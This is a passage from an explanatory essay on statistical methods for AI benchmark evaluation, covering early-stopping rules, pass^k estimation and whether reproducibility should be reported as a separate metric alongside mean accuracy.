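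For m = 0.5 and λ = 1, the money grows by half after a correct answer and shrinks by half after a wrong one. Eight correct answers in a row turn $1 into $25.63, which rules out an accuracy of 50%. The ordinary Wilson interval would exclude 50% after only four. If the true accuracy is 70%, the money grows by about 8% per attempt in the long run and typically reaches $20 after around 40 attempts.

This freedom requires a wider interval. For normally distributed scores, a standard confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval, even at the sample size for which the tester has tuned it. A tester who will check only a few times can use narrower intervals. For five equally spaced checks, a multiplier of 2.41 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall chance of a miss at 5% and makes the intervals only 23% wider than ordinary ones.

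Hsu and Shekhar also combined confidence sequences with the question-selection model of Wu and colleagues. In tests on simulated models with 500 questions, no selection rule was always best, and choosing questions at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules. One reason is that the method must give more weight to results from questions that were unlikely to be selected. A single such result can greatly change the gambler's money, so the bets have to be small to avoid debt, and the evidence accumulates slowly. Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary.

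### The UK AI Security Institute's stopping rule

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published *optstop*, software for deciding when to end an evaluation of an AI model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. After each batch of attempts, the software calculates a 97% Bayesian credible interval for the average score, and stops the evaluation when the interval is less than 5 points wide. It applies a similar rule to individual items, so it can stop testing items with consistent results early while continuing with others.

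A second rule, which has the weakness described in the previous section, ends the test when the interval seems to have stopped narrowing. On simulated data, with a more lenient setting than the default, the software using this rule stopped after about a fifth to a quarter of the planned attempts, whether the target width was 5 points or 0.5. A tester who relies on this rule may therefore not get the precision requested.

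Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, ordered grades and continuous marks) with low, medium and high performance. The pass-or-fail settings used mathematics and knowledge questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the others used writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each setting, the model made ten attempts at about 200 items. The software recorded when it would have stopped but let the test continue, so that Pilditch could compare the shortened test with the full one.

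The rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, with an average of 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous marks, which carry more information per attempt. Scores from the shortened and full runs differed by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 at most.

The percentage reduction in attempts depends on how many were originally planned. Testing of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 attempts, a reduction of 59%. If the plan had been five attempts per item instead of ten, the reduction would have been 18%. The shortened test is also part of the full test, so their scores agree more closely than scores from two separate tests would. Pilditch compared them this way to isolate the effect of stopping.

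A stricter analysis tested whether stopping early changed the average item score by less than a set margin (2 points for pass-or-fail scores). The change was clearly within the margin in six settings, and the result was inconclusive in three. Combining all nine settings put the average effect between −0.2 and +0.3 points. This is good evidence that the rule does not bias scores in one direction, but weaker evidence about how far off a single shortened test might be.

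A Bayesian credible interval depends only on the prior and the data, so the decision to stop does not change it. This does not mean that 97% of such intervals will contain the true value in repeated use, and Pilditch says that the software guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage. In a simulation without early stopping, 94% intervals contained the true population accuracy only about 80% of the time.

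The difference between the fixed-benchmark and population readings is enough to explain this gap, though Pilditch attributes it partly to limited data. In the simulation, the choice of items and the randomness of ten attempts per item contributed equally to the variance. An interval that accounts only for the randomness of the attempts would be too narrow by a factor of √2 and contain the population accuracy 82% of the time. The 5-point width therefore describes the score on the items tested, not on new items of the same kind.

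Adaptive allocation has the same limitation. In the earlier example of 100 items with five attempts each, reducing the noise from the attempts by a third would narrow the population interval by only about 1%.

### Limits in the worst case

All these methods save attempts by making an informed guess about where uncertainty remains. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, proved limits on what any method can achieve without such a guess. In their setup, the tester sees only part of a grid of tasks, each with several planned runs, and estimates the average over the whole grid. The interval for that average must be valid for every possible pattern of results.

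Suppose five runs are planned per task, the tester sees one run of each task, and about 40% of those runs succeed. If all five runs of every task agree, the observed score is exactly right. If every task succeeds in exactly two of its five runs, the true score is exactly 40% and the observed score differs from it by chance. One run per task cannot distinguish these cases, so a valid interval has to allow for both. For large benchmarks, the interval's average width must in some cases be at least about 0.29/√M, where M is the number of tasks. With 880 tasks this is about 1 percentage point, even if the system is perfectly consistent and the observed score has no error.

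Repeating some of the tasks helps, because it gives evidence that the runs agree. Cheng and colleagues proved that with t repeats, and at least one run of every task, the best possible width for a perfectly consistent system shrinks in proportion to

1/√(M(t + 1))

In the worst case, choosing later runs based on earlier results improves on this by at most a constant factor. A few contrary results could be anywhere among the unseen runs, and the earlier results don't show where. The tester can do about as well by choosing the repeats at random before the test starts.

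Cheng and colleagues tested this random design on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using 880 tasks with five runs each. They sampled one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks, and used the number of disagreements to calculate the interval. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the whole grid. The median reduction was 30.6%. But when each run was a series of up to 1,000 responses, the method gave a narrower interval in only 27 of 528 comparisons.

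These limits are consistent with the gains that Shen and colleagues found. They assume that each item has a fixed success rate and that attempts are independent, and they measure the average gain over real benchmarks. But Cheng and colleagues allow any pattern of results, including ones that real systems are unlikely to produce.

### Rare successes

A system that solves an item once in 100 attempts will usually fail every time in a short test. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Missing that success has little effect on mean accuracy, since treating one such item as impossible changes the score on a 100-item benchmark by 0.01 percentage points. But it is a serious error if the test is meant to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

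Adaptive methods can make this worse, because repeated failure looks like certainty. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be less than 1 point wide instead of 5.

None of the nine settings in Pilditch's main test had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data, in which 0.65% of 2,000 attempts succeeded. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, the software continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. If the software compares its own estimate with the threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard at the default setting, and the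 test could still stop too soon.

### Too few attempts for pass^k

Adaptive sampling methods designed for mean accuracy conflict most directly with reproducibility when the metric is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at an item succeed. These methods make fewer attempts at items that look consistent, but a tester needs at least k attempts at an item to estimate its pass^k without bias.

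In the pass-or-fail setting with the lowest performance, optstop would have stopped after 318 attempts at 200 items, or 1.6 per item. With continuous marks and low performance, it would have stopped after one attempt at each of 54 items. The scores were close to those of the full tests, but the shortened data can't be used to estimate how often the system repeats its results. The allocation method of Shen and colleagues guarantees more attempts per item, but with an average budget of eight, some items may get only five, which is too few to estimate pass^8. Equal allocation of the same budget would give every item the eight attempts needed.

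The two measures also call for attempts at different items. A small error in an item's estimated success rate changes pᵏ by about k × pᵏ⁻¹ times as much, so the allocation that best estimates pass^k is approximately

nᵢ ∝ k × pᵢᵏ⁻¹ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

To estimate mean accuracy, an item with a success rate of 0.5 should get 2.3 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 0.95. To estimate pass^8, the item at 0.95 should get about 39 times as many as the item at 0.5. An item that succeeds half the time almost never succeeds eight times in a row, so its exact rate has little effect on pass^8. An item at 0.95 succeeds eight times in a row 66% of the time, and one at 0.99 does so 92% of the time. A method designed for mean accuracy therefore makes too few attempts on the nearly reliable items that determine pass^8.

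A tester who wants both measures can first give every item k attempts and then allocate the rest adaptively. The estimate of pass^k should use only those first k attempts, because the number of later attempts depends on the results.

If pass^k is the only aim, the tester can also stop testing each item at its first failure, which settles that item's result. For pass^8 on 100 items, System A from the earlier comparison, which always solves 70 items and never solves the other 30, would need 590 attempts instead of 800. System B, which solves every item with probability 0.7, would need about 314. The savings are smallest for dependable systems, which rarely fail early. Cheng and colleagues show that in the worst case, when every failure comes on the last attempt, stopping early saves no attempts, so a tester with a strict budget can count on completing only as many items as the budget would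 cover at k attempts each.

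## Should reproducibility be reported as a metric of its own?

The case for a separate reproducibility metric rests on five premises:

1. People use benchmark scores to decide which systems to adopt and which methods count as progress.
2. A single score leaves out variation large enough to change those decisions.
3. Variation matters to users even when they know the mean exactly.
4. Nobody can work out the variation from the mean.
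5. Testers can measure it at an acceptable cost.

An ordinary error bar would satisfy premises 1 and 2, so the claim that reproducibility needs its own metric depends mainly on premises 3 and 4.

### What people do with scores

Potamitis and colleagues assert that single scores guide leaderboards, model choice and deployment decisions. Developers do act as if scores matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, opens with single scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) and 100% on ExploitBench. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores around the time of the launch. Some experts wondered whether the company had rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said doing so would help its marketing.

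There is less evidence that buyers rely on these numbers. A company choosing a model can test a few candidates on its own work, and price or data protection may matter more than a few points of accuracy. But public scores probably influence which candidates it tests. Researchers depend on scores more directly, since many papers on coding agents present gains of 2 or 3 points as progress.

### Reporting practice in 2026

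Developers now often repeat their tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged the scores in its June 2026 system card (the technical report published with a model) over five trials. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* describes averaging over multiple trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. Both companies took most of their rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications. This saves money, but the compared systems may have run under different settings, and a reader without the item-level results cannot make a paired comparison.

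Some reports omit more basic information. Reuel and Hardy told Fortune that the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without that number, a reader can't calculate even the upper limit on run-to-run variation.

Leaderboards repeat some tests but not others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests. Tests that make up 45% of the index get one attempt per item, tests that make up 40% get three, and the remaining 15% get five. One of the single-attempt tests has 3,000 factual questions, so repeating it would add little precision to the mean. Another, AA-Briefcase, has only 91 office tasks but counts for 15% of the index. Epoch AI's capabilities index includes a lower and an upper bound for each model's score.

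Error bars are becoming more common, but readers often can't tell what they represent. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Stats for Evals), found that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. If two of these bars just touch and the scores are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is 0.6%. Arawjo found one report that used 95% intervals, from the evaluation organisation METR. He also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

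A label may also omit whether the error bar describes the same items or new ones. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic chart whose error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this resamples the attempts but not the items, so the bars describe the fixed benchmark. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 seem to have error bars that describe new items. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that the standard errors for those results were 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. That benchmark has 70 tasks, so with five trials per task the standard error on the fixed benchmark could not exceed √(0.25/350), or 2.7 points. If Anthropic again used five trials, its figures must include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

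A developer could settle the question by labelling the interval "benchmark accuracy" or "generalized accuracy", the terms Keller and colleagues at NIST use.

### Is the missing variation large enough?

Identical runs of the same coding agent differed by up to 6 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. Rankings are especially unreliable on small benchmarks with low scores. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 106 tasks in business software and reported its main results without confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.7 completed four tasks (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 1.5% to 9.3% and 0.5% to 6.6%, so the result is very weak evidence about which model is better.

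Publishing single scores also lets researchers report only their best run. If a system's run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the true mean on average. A reader who sees only that score can't tell whether it came from a typical run or the best of several.

Critics can reply that scores often vary more with the choice of items than between reruns. Suppose each test in the Artificial Analysis index has the variances in the earlier example, W = 0.06 and B = 0.18. Without AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings instead of pass rates, the remaining eight tests would give the index a standard error of about 0.4 points if the same items were rerun and 1.4 points if new items were drawn. Repeating every test indefinitely would remove the 0.4 but leave most of the 1.4.

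The objection is much weaker for paired comparisons, where the randomness of the answers often matters more than the choice of items.

Changes in the test itself can matter more than either, and an interval from repeated runs doesn't cover such changes. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Astra scored 63% with one harness (the program that connects a model to the test) and 99% with another. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that new grading models and a corrected dataset moved most scores on its index by less than a point, but raised one by 2.7 points.

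Premise 2 therefore holds for close comparisons, particularly on small benchmarks, but not when the gap is wide. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and its predecessor scored 24.7%. Even with a standard error of 4.5 points on each score, the gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference.

### Who cares about variation if the mean is known?

Suppose a firm earns $1 from each correct answer and loses $2 on each wrong one. At 70% accuracy, it makes an average of 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $2 = $0.10 per answer. The average is the same whether the system always fails on the same kinds of question or fails at random. If 10,000 customers each ask a different question, the firm should make about $1,000 either way, so it has no reason to pay for consistency.

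The firm does have a reason to prefer the consistent system if the same kinds of question recur. It can then learn which 30% the system gets wrong and give those to its staff. If the firm makes $0.20 on each question the staff answer, its average rises to 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0.20 = $0.76. With a system that fails at random, the firm can't tell which questions to pass on, so its best option is to give them all to the staff and make $0.20 on each. Both systems are 70% accurate, but the consistent one is worth $0.56 more per question.

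Consistency can also matter for fairness. If two people submit identical loan applications, they should get the same decision, and a lender can't excuse different decisions by saying the system is right 70% of the time.

But consistent errors help the firm only because it can find out where the system fails. A customer who can't check the answer may ask again, get the same wrong answer and trust it more. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, shows the problem with ranking agents by consistency alone. An agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.70 for consistency, which places it above agents with 71.5% and 74.7% accuracy, which score 0.67 and 0.63. The page also lists accuracy, so readers can see the problem, but the consistency column alone is not enough to choose an agent.

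Variation helps users who can check answers. If a system solves every task with probability 0.7 on each attempt, a programmer with reliable tests can solve 97.3% of tasks within three attempts, using an average of 1.39 attempts per task. A system that always solves the same 70% of tasks gains nothing from retries. Even without tests, a majority vote over 15 attempts would raise the first system's accuracy to 95%.

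This advantage depends on good checks and on mistakes that can be undone. If the programmer's tests wrongly accept one faulty program in ten, about 4% of the accepted programs will be faulty. Retrying does not help if an agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

Premise 3 is therefore true for many users, but they do not all want the same thing. Since pass@2 is the mean plus W and pass^2 is the mean minus W, within-item variance raises the success rate of a user who can pick out the right answer from two by exactly as much as it lowers the success rate of a user who needs both to be right. A leaderboard that always counts a low W as good will mislead some readers.

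### Can readers work out consistency from accuracy?

The mean does limit W and pass^k, and the possible ranges of both shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

| Mean accuracy | Highest possible W | Possible range of pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 17% to 70% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 59% to 90% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 90% to 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.5% to 99.9% |

A separate reproducibility metric would add little to a mean accuracy of 99.9%, unless users need very many successes in a row. With a mean accuracy of 99%, the chance of 100 successes in a row could still be as low as 37%.

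Leaderboard scores do not stay near 100% for long, however, because the people who run leaderboards replace tests that have become too easy. Dropping the easy problems can make the remaining results less consistent. For its index, Artificial Analysis took the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40. Removing problems that those models always solved raises the average W across the benchmark, at least for those models.

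When accuracy is not close to 100%, consistency can differ from it a great deal. In the GAIA table, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72 for outcome consistency, and one with 71.5% accuracy scores 0.70. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* reports that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. This is indirect evidence because the reliability score includes more than consistency, but *Key Findings* also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

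A more recent example is Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a data-analysis test of 80 tasks in which a different model leads on each measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on pass^5 with 62.5%, Inkling 2 Small leads on mean accuracy with 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini leads on pass@5. Inkling 2 Mini solved at least 72 tasks at least once but at most 49 every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least 23 tasks.

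The order of the leaders is less certain. Astra's mean could be as high as 70.5%, only three attempts in 400 behind Inkling 2 Small, and Astra's lead over the Inkling models on pass^5 could be a single task. The mixed results are good evidence that the mean leaves something out, but a second test could fail to show the same change of leader.

A larger model can be less consistent than a smaller one. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in written instructions, and repeated each request two to five times. Agreement between two lists was the number of entries they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. On the 18 instructions that both models completed, average agreement was 0.39 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.77 for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Sarkar found no such drop in the other two model families.

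### Can testers afford it?

Repeating a test costs from about a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars, so premise 5 is true of only some tests.

A tester can repeat a random subset of items instead of all of them, because pass^k and W are averages over items and the subset gives an unbiased estimate of both. The Artificial Analysis index takes about 6,400 attempts per model. Repeating all of its single-attempt tests once would add about 4,700 attempts. Repeating 100 random items from each of the three largest single-attempt tests four times would add 1,200, and would estimate pass^5 on each test with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

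Repeated runs are unnecessary when a model answers a multiple-choice question in one token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, because the probability of the correct token is the item success rate p. Miller recommends using these probabilities to estimate the mean more precisely. They would also give W and pass^k from a single pass. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning sampled in that run.

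Reproducibility also has to be measured again for each new version of a system, because a measurement applies only to the version tested. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison were no longer available from the provider ten weeks later, so nobody could repeat that comparison as designed.

### Perfect scores from stored answers

A developer could get a perfect consistency score by saving the answer to every question and returning it when the question is repeated. A system that solved each item with probability 0.7 would still get about 70% of them right in the first run, and every later run would be identical. The standard deviation would fall to zero, agreement would rise to 100%, and pass^5 would rise from 17% to about 70%.

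The system would be no better at answering new questions. A user who can check answers would be worse off, because retrying would no longer help. Reporting mean accuracy alongside pass^5 would not reveal the trick, because a system that reliably solves 70% of the items would get the same results.

The formulas for pass^k assume that each attempt is new, so the tester has to make sure it is. Sarkar, for example, turned caching off. When a provider controls the system, a tester can reword some of the items slightly and check whether the answers suddenly become less consistent. That test also measures robustness to wording, so the tester should report it separately. Storing answers has legitimate uses, such as giving an auditor the same output that a customer saw. But developers should not treat consistency as a target on its own, because they could reach it just by storing answers.

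### Three positions

Some researchers think that careful error bars on the mean are enough. Miller proposes reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For every comparison, he proposes reporting the paired difference, its interval and the correlation between the scores. In his invented example, one model leads another by 3.1 points on the 164 HumanEval problems, but the interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 7.2, so the lead may be due to chance. This approach uses standard statistics, applies to any test and lets benchmark users judge whether one system is better than another, which is what most of them want to know.

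According to Kübler and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues had earlier found that compressing a model hardly changed its accuracy but changed many individual results, and concluded that accuracy was the wrong measure. Kübler and colleagues reply that individual results often change even when nobody has altered the model. Their paired test on accuracy can detect a real drop of only 0.3 points. Items on which results rarely change add nothing to this test, so the team left them out and shortened one benchmark by nearly half.

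But an error bar on the mean does not measure consistency, and it can even be narrower for the less consistent system. Suppose the consistent System A and the inconsistent System B from the earlier comparison are each run five times on the 100 items. If the items are treated as a sample from a larger population, A's interval is ±9.0 points and B's is only ±4.0, because repeated attempts average out B's randomness but provide no new information about A. If the benchmark is treated as fixed, A's interval is zero and B's is still ±4.0, so a reader who takes a narrow bar as a sign of dependability would be right only in this second case.

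A second group, which includes Potamitis and colleagues, wants consistency reported in its own column. A user usually sees one answer, not an average over thousands. Reporting consistency separately would show users how far to trust a single answer and give developers a reason to improve consistency. It would also show whether an improvement made a system more accurate, more consistent or both, which a combined measure such as pass^k cannot.

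Consistency scores need error bars too. In the comparison of eight models, Sarkar could identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. When Sarkar resampled the instructions, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, while the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements also gave different results for four of the eight models.

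The third position is that the choice of metric should depend on how the model will be used. Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check proofs by computer, the mean suits a firm that answers many unrelated questions, and pass^k suits someone who lets an agent work unsupervised. Artificial Analysis chose pass^5 as the headline measure for AA-AnalystAgent because businesses that hand analysis to an agent need it to be right every time. All three measures are based on correct answers, so a system that always fails can never score above one that usually succeeds.

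The publisher of a general leaderboard doesn't know how readers will use the systems, and the choice of k can change the ranking. If the publisher released the result of every attempt, readers could calculate the measure they need.

The third position best addresses the objections about retries and consistent errors, so it is the best guide to choosing a headline number. That number still needs error bars, because pass^k and pass@k are estimates too. A separate consistency column is most useful to developers trying to find out why a system fails.

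### A minimum report

A short report can serve readers who hold any of the three positions. This one describes an invented system, using the 100 items and five runs from the earlier example.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| System and date | Model X, version of 1 November 2026, tested 2–4 December 2026 |
| Settings | Default temperature, high reasoning effort, harness version 1.4, command-line access, 30-minute limit, stored answers off, automatic scoring |
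| Items | 100, none from the same source |
| Runs | 5, planned in advance and all reported |
| Mean accuracy | 60% |
| 95% interval for these items | 57.9% to 62.1% |
| 95% interval for new items of the same kind | 51.4% to 68.6% |
| Consistency over five attempts | 46 items solved every time, 25 sometimes, 29 never |
| Cost per attempt | Mean $0.10, median $0.055, 95th percentile $0.33 |
| Total cost | $50, or $0.17 per correct answer, with 45% spent on failed attempts |

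The consistency row gives both pass^5 (46%) and pass@5 (71%). A user who can check answers can expect the system to solve about 71% of similar items within five attempts, while a user who needs all five attempts to be correct can expect that on about 46%. Both figures come from only 100 items, and the 95% Wilson interval for pass^5 on similar items is 37% to 56%.

Evaluation reports need to state settings as carefully as results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gave the wrong effort level for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, and the company corrected the error two days after publication. Anyone who tried to reproduce the result before the correction would have used the wrong configuration.

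A report that compares two systems should add the paired difference and its interval. Sarkar also recommends publishing the raw output of every run and the share of resamples in which each system keeps its rank. The raw output lets other researchers apply a different scoring rule or correct a mistake without repeating the runs.

A tester who can run the test only once can still report everything except the interval for these items and the consistency row, which should read "not measured". The interval for new items would be slightly wider.
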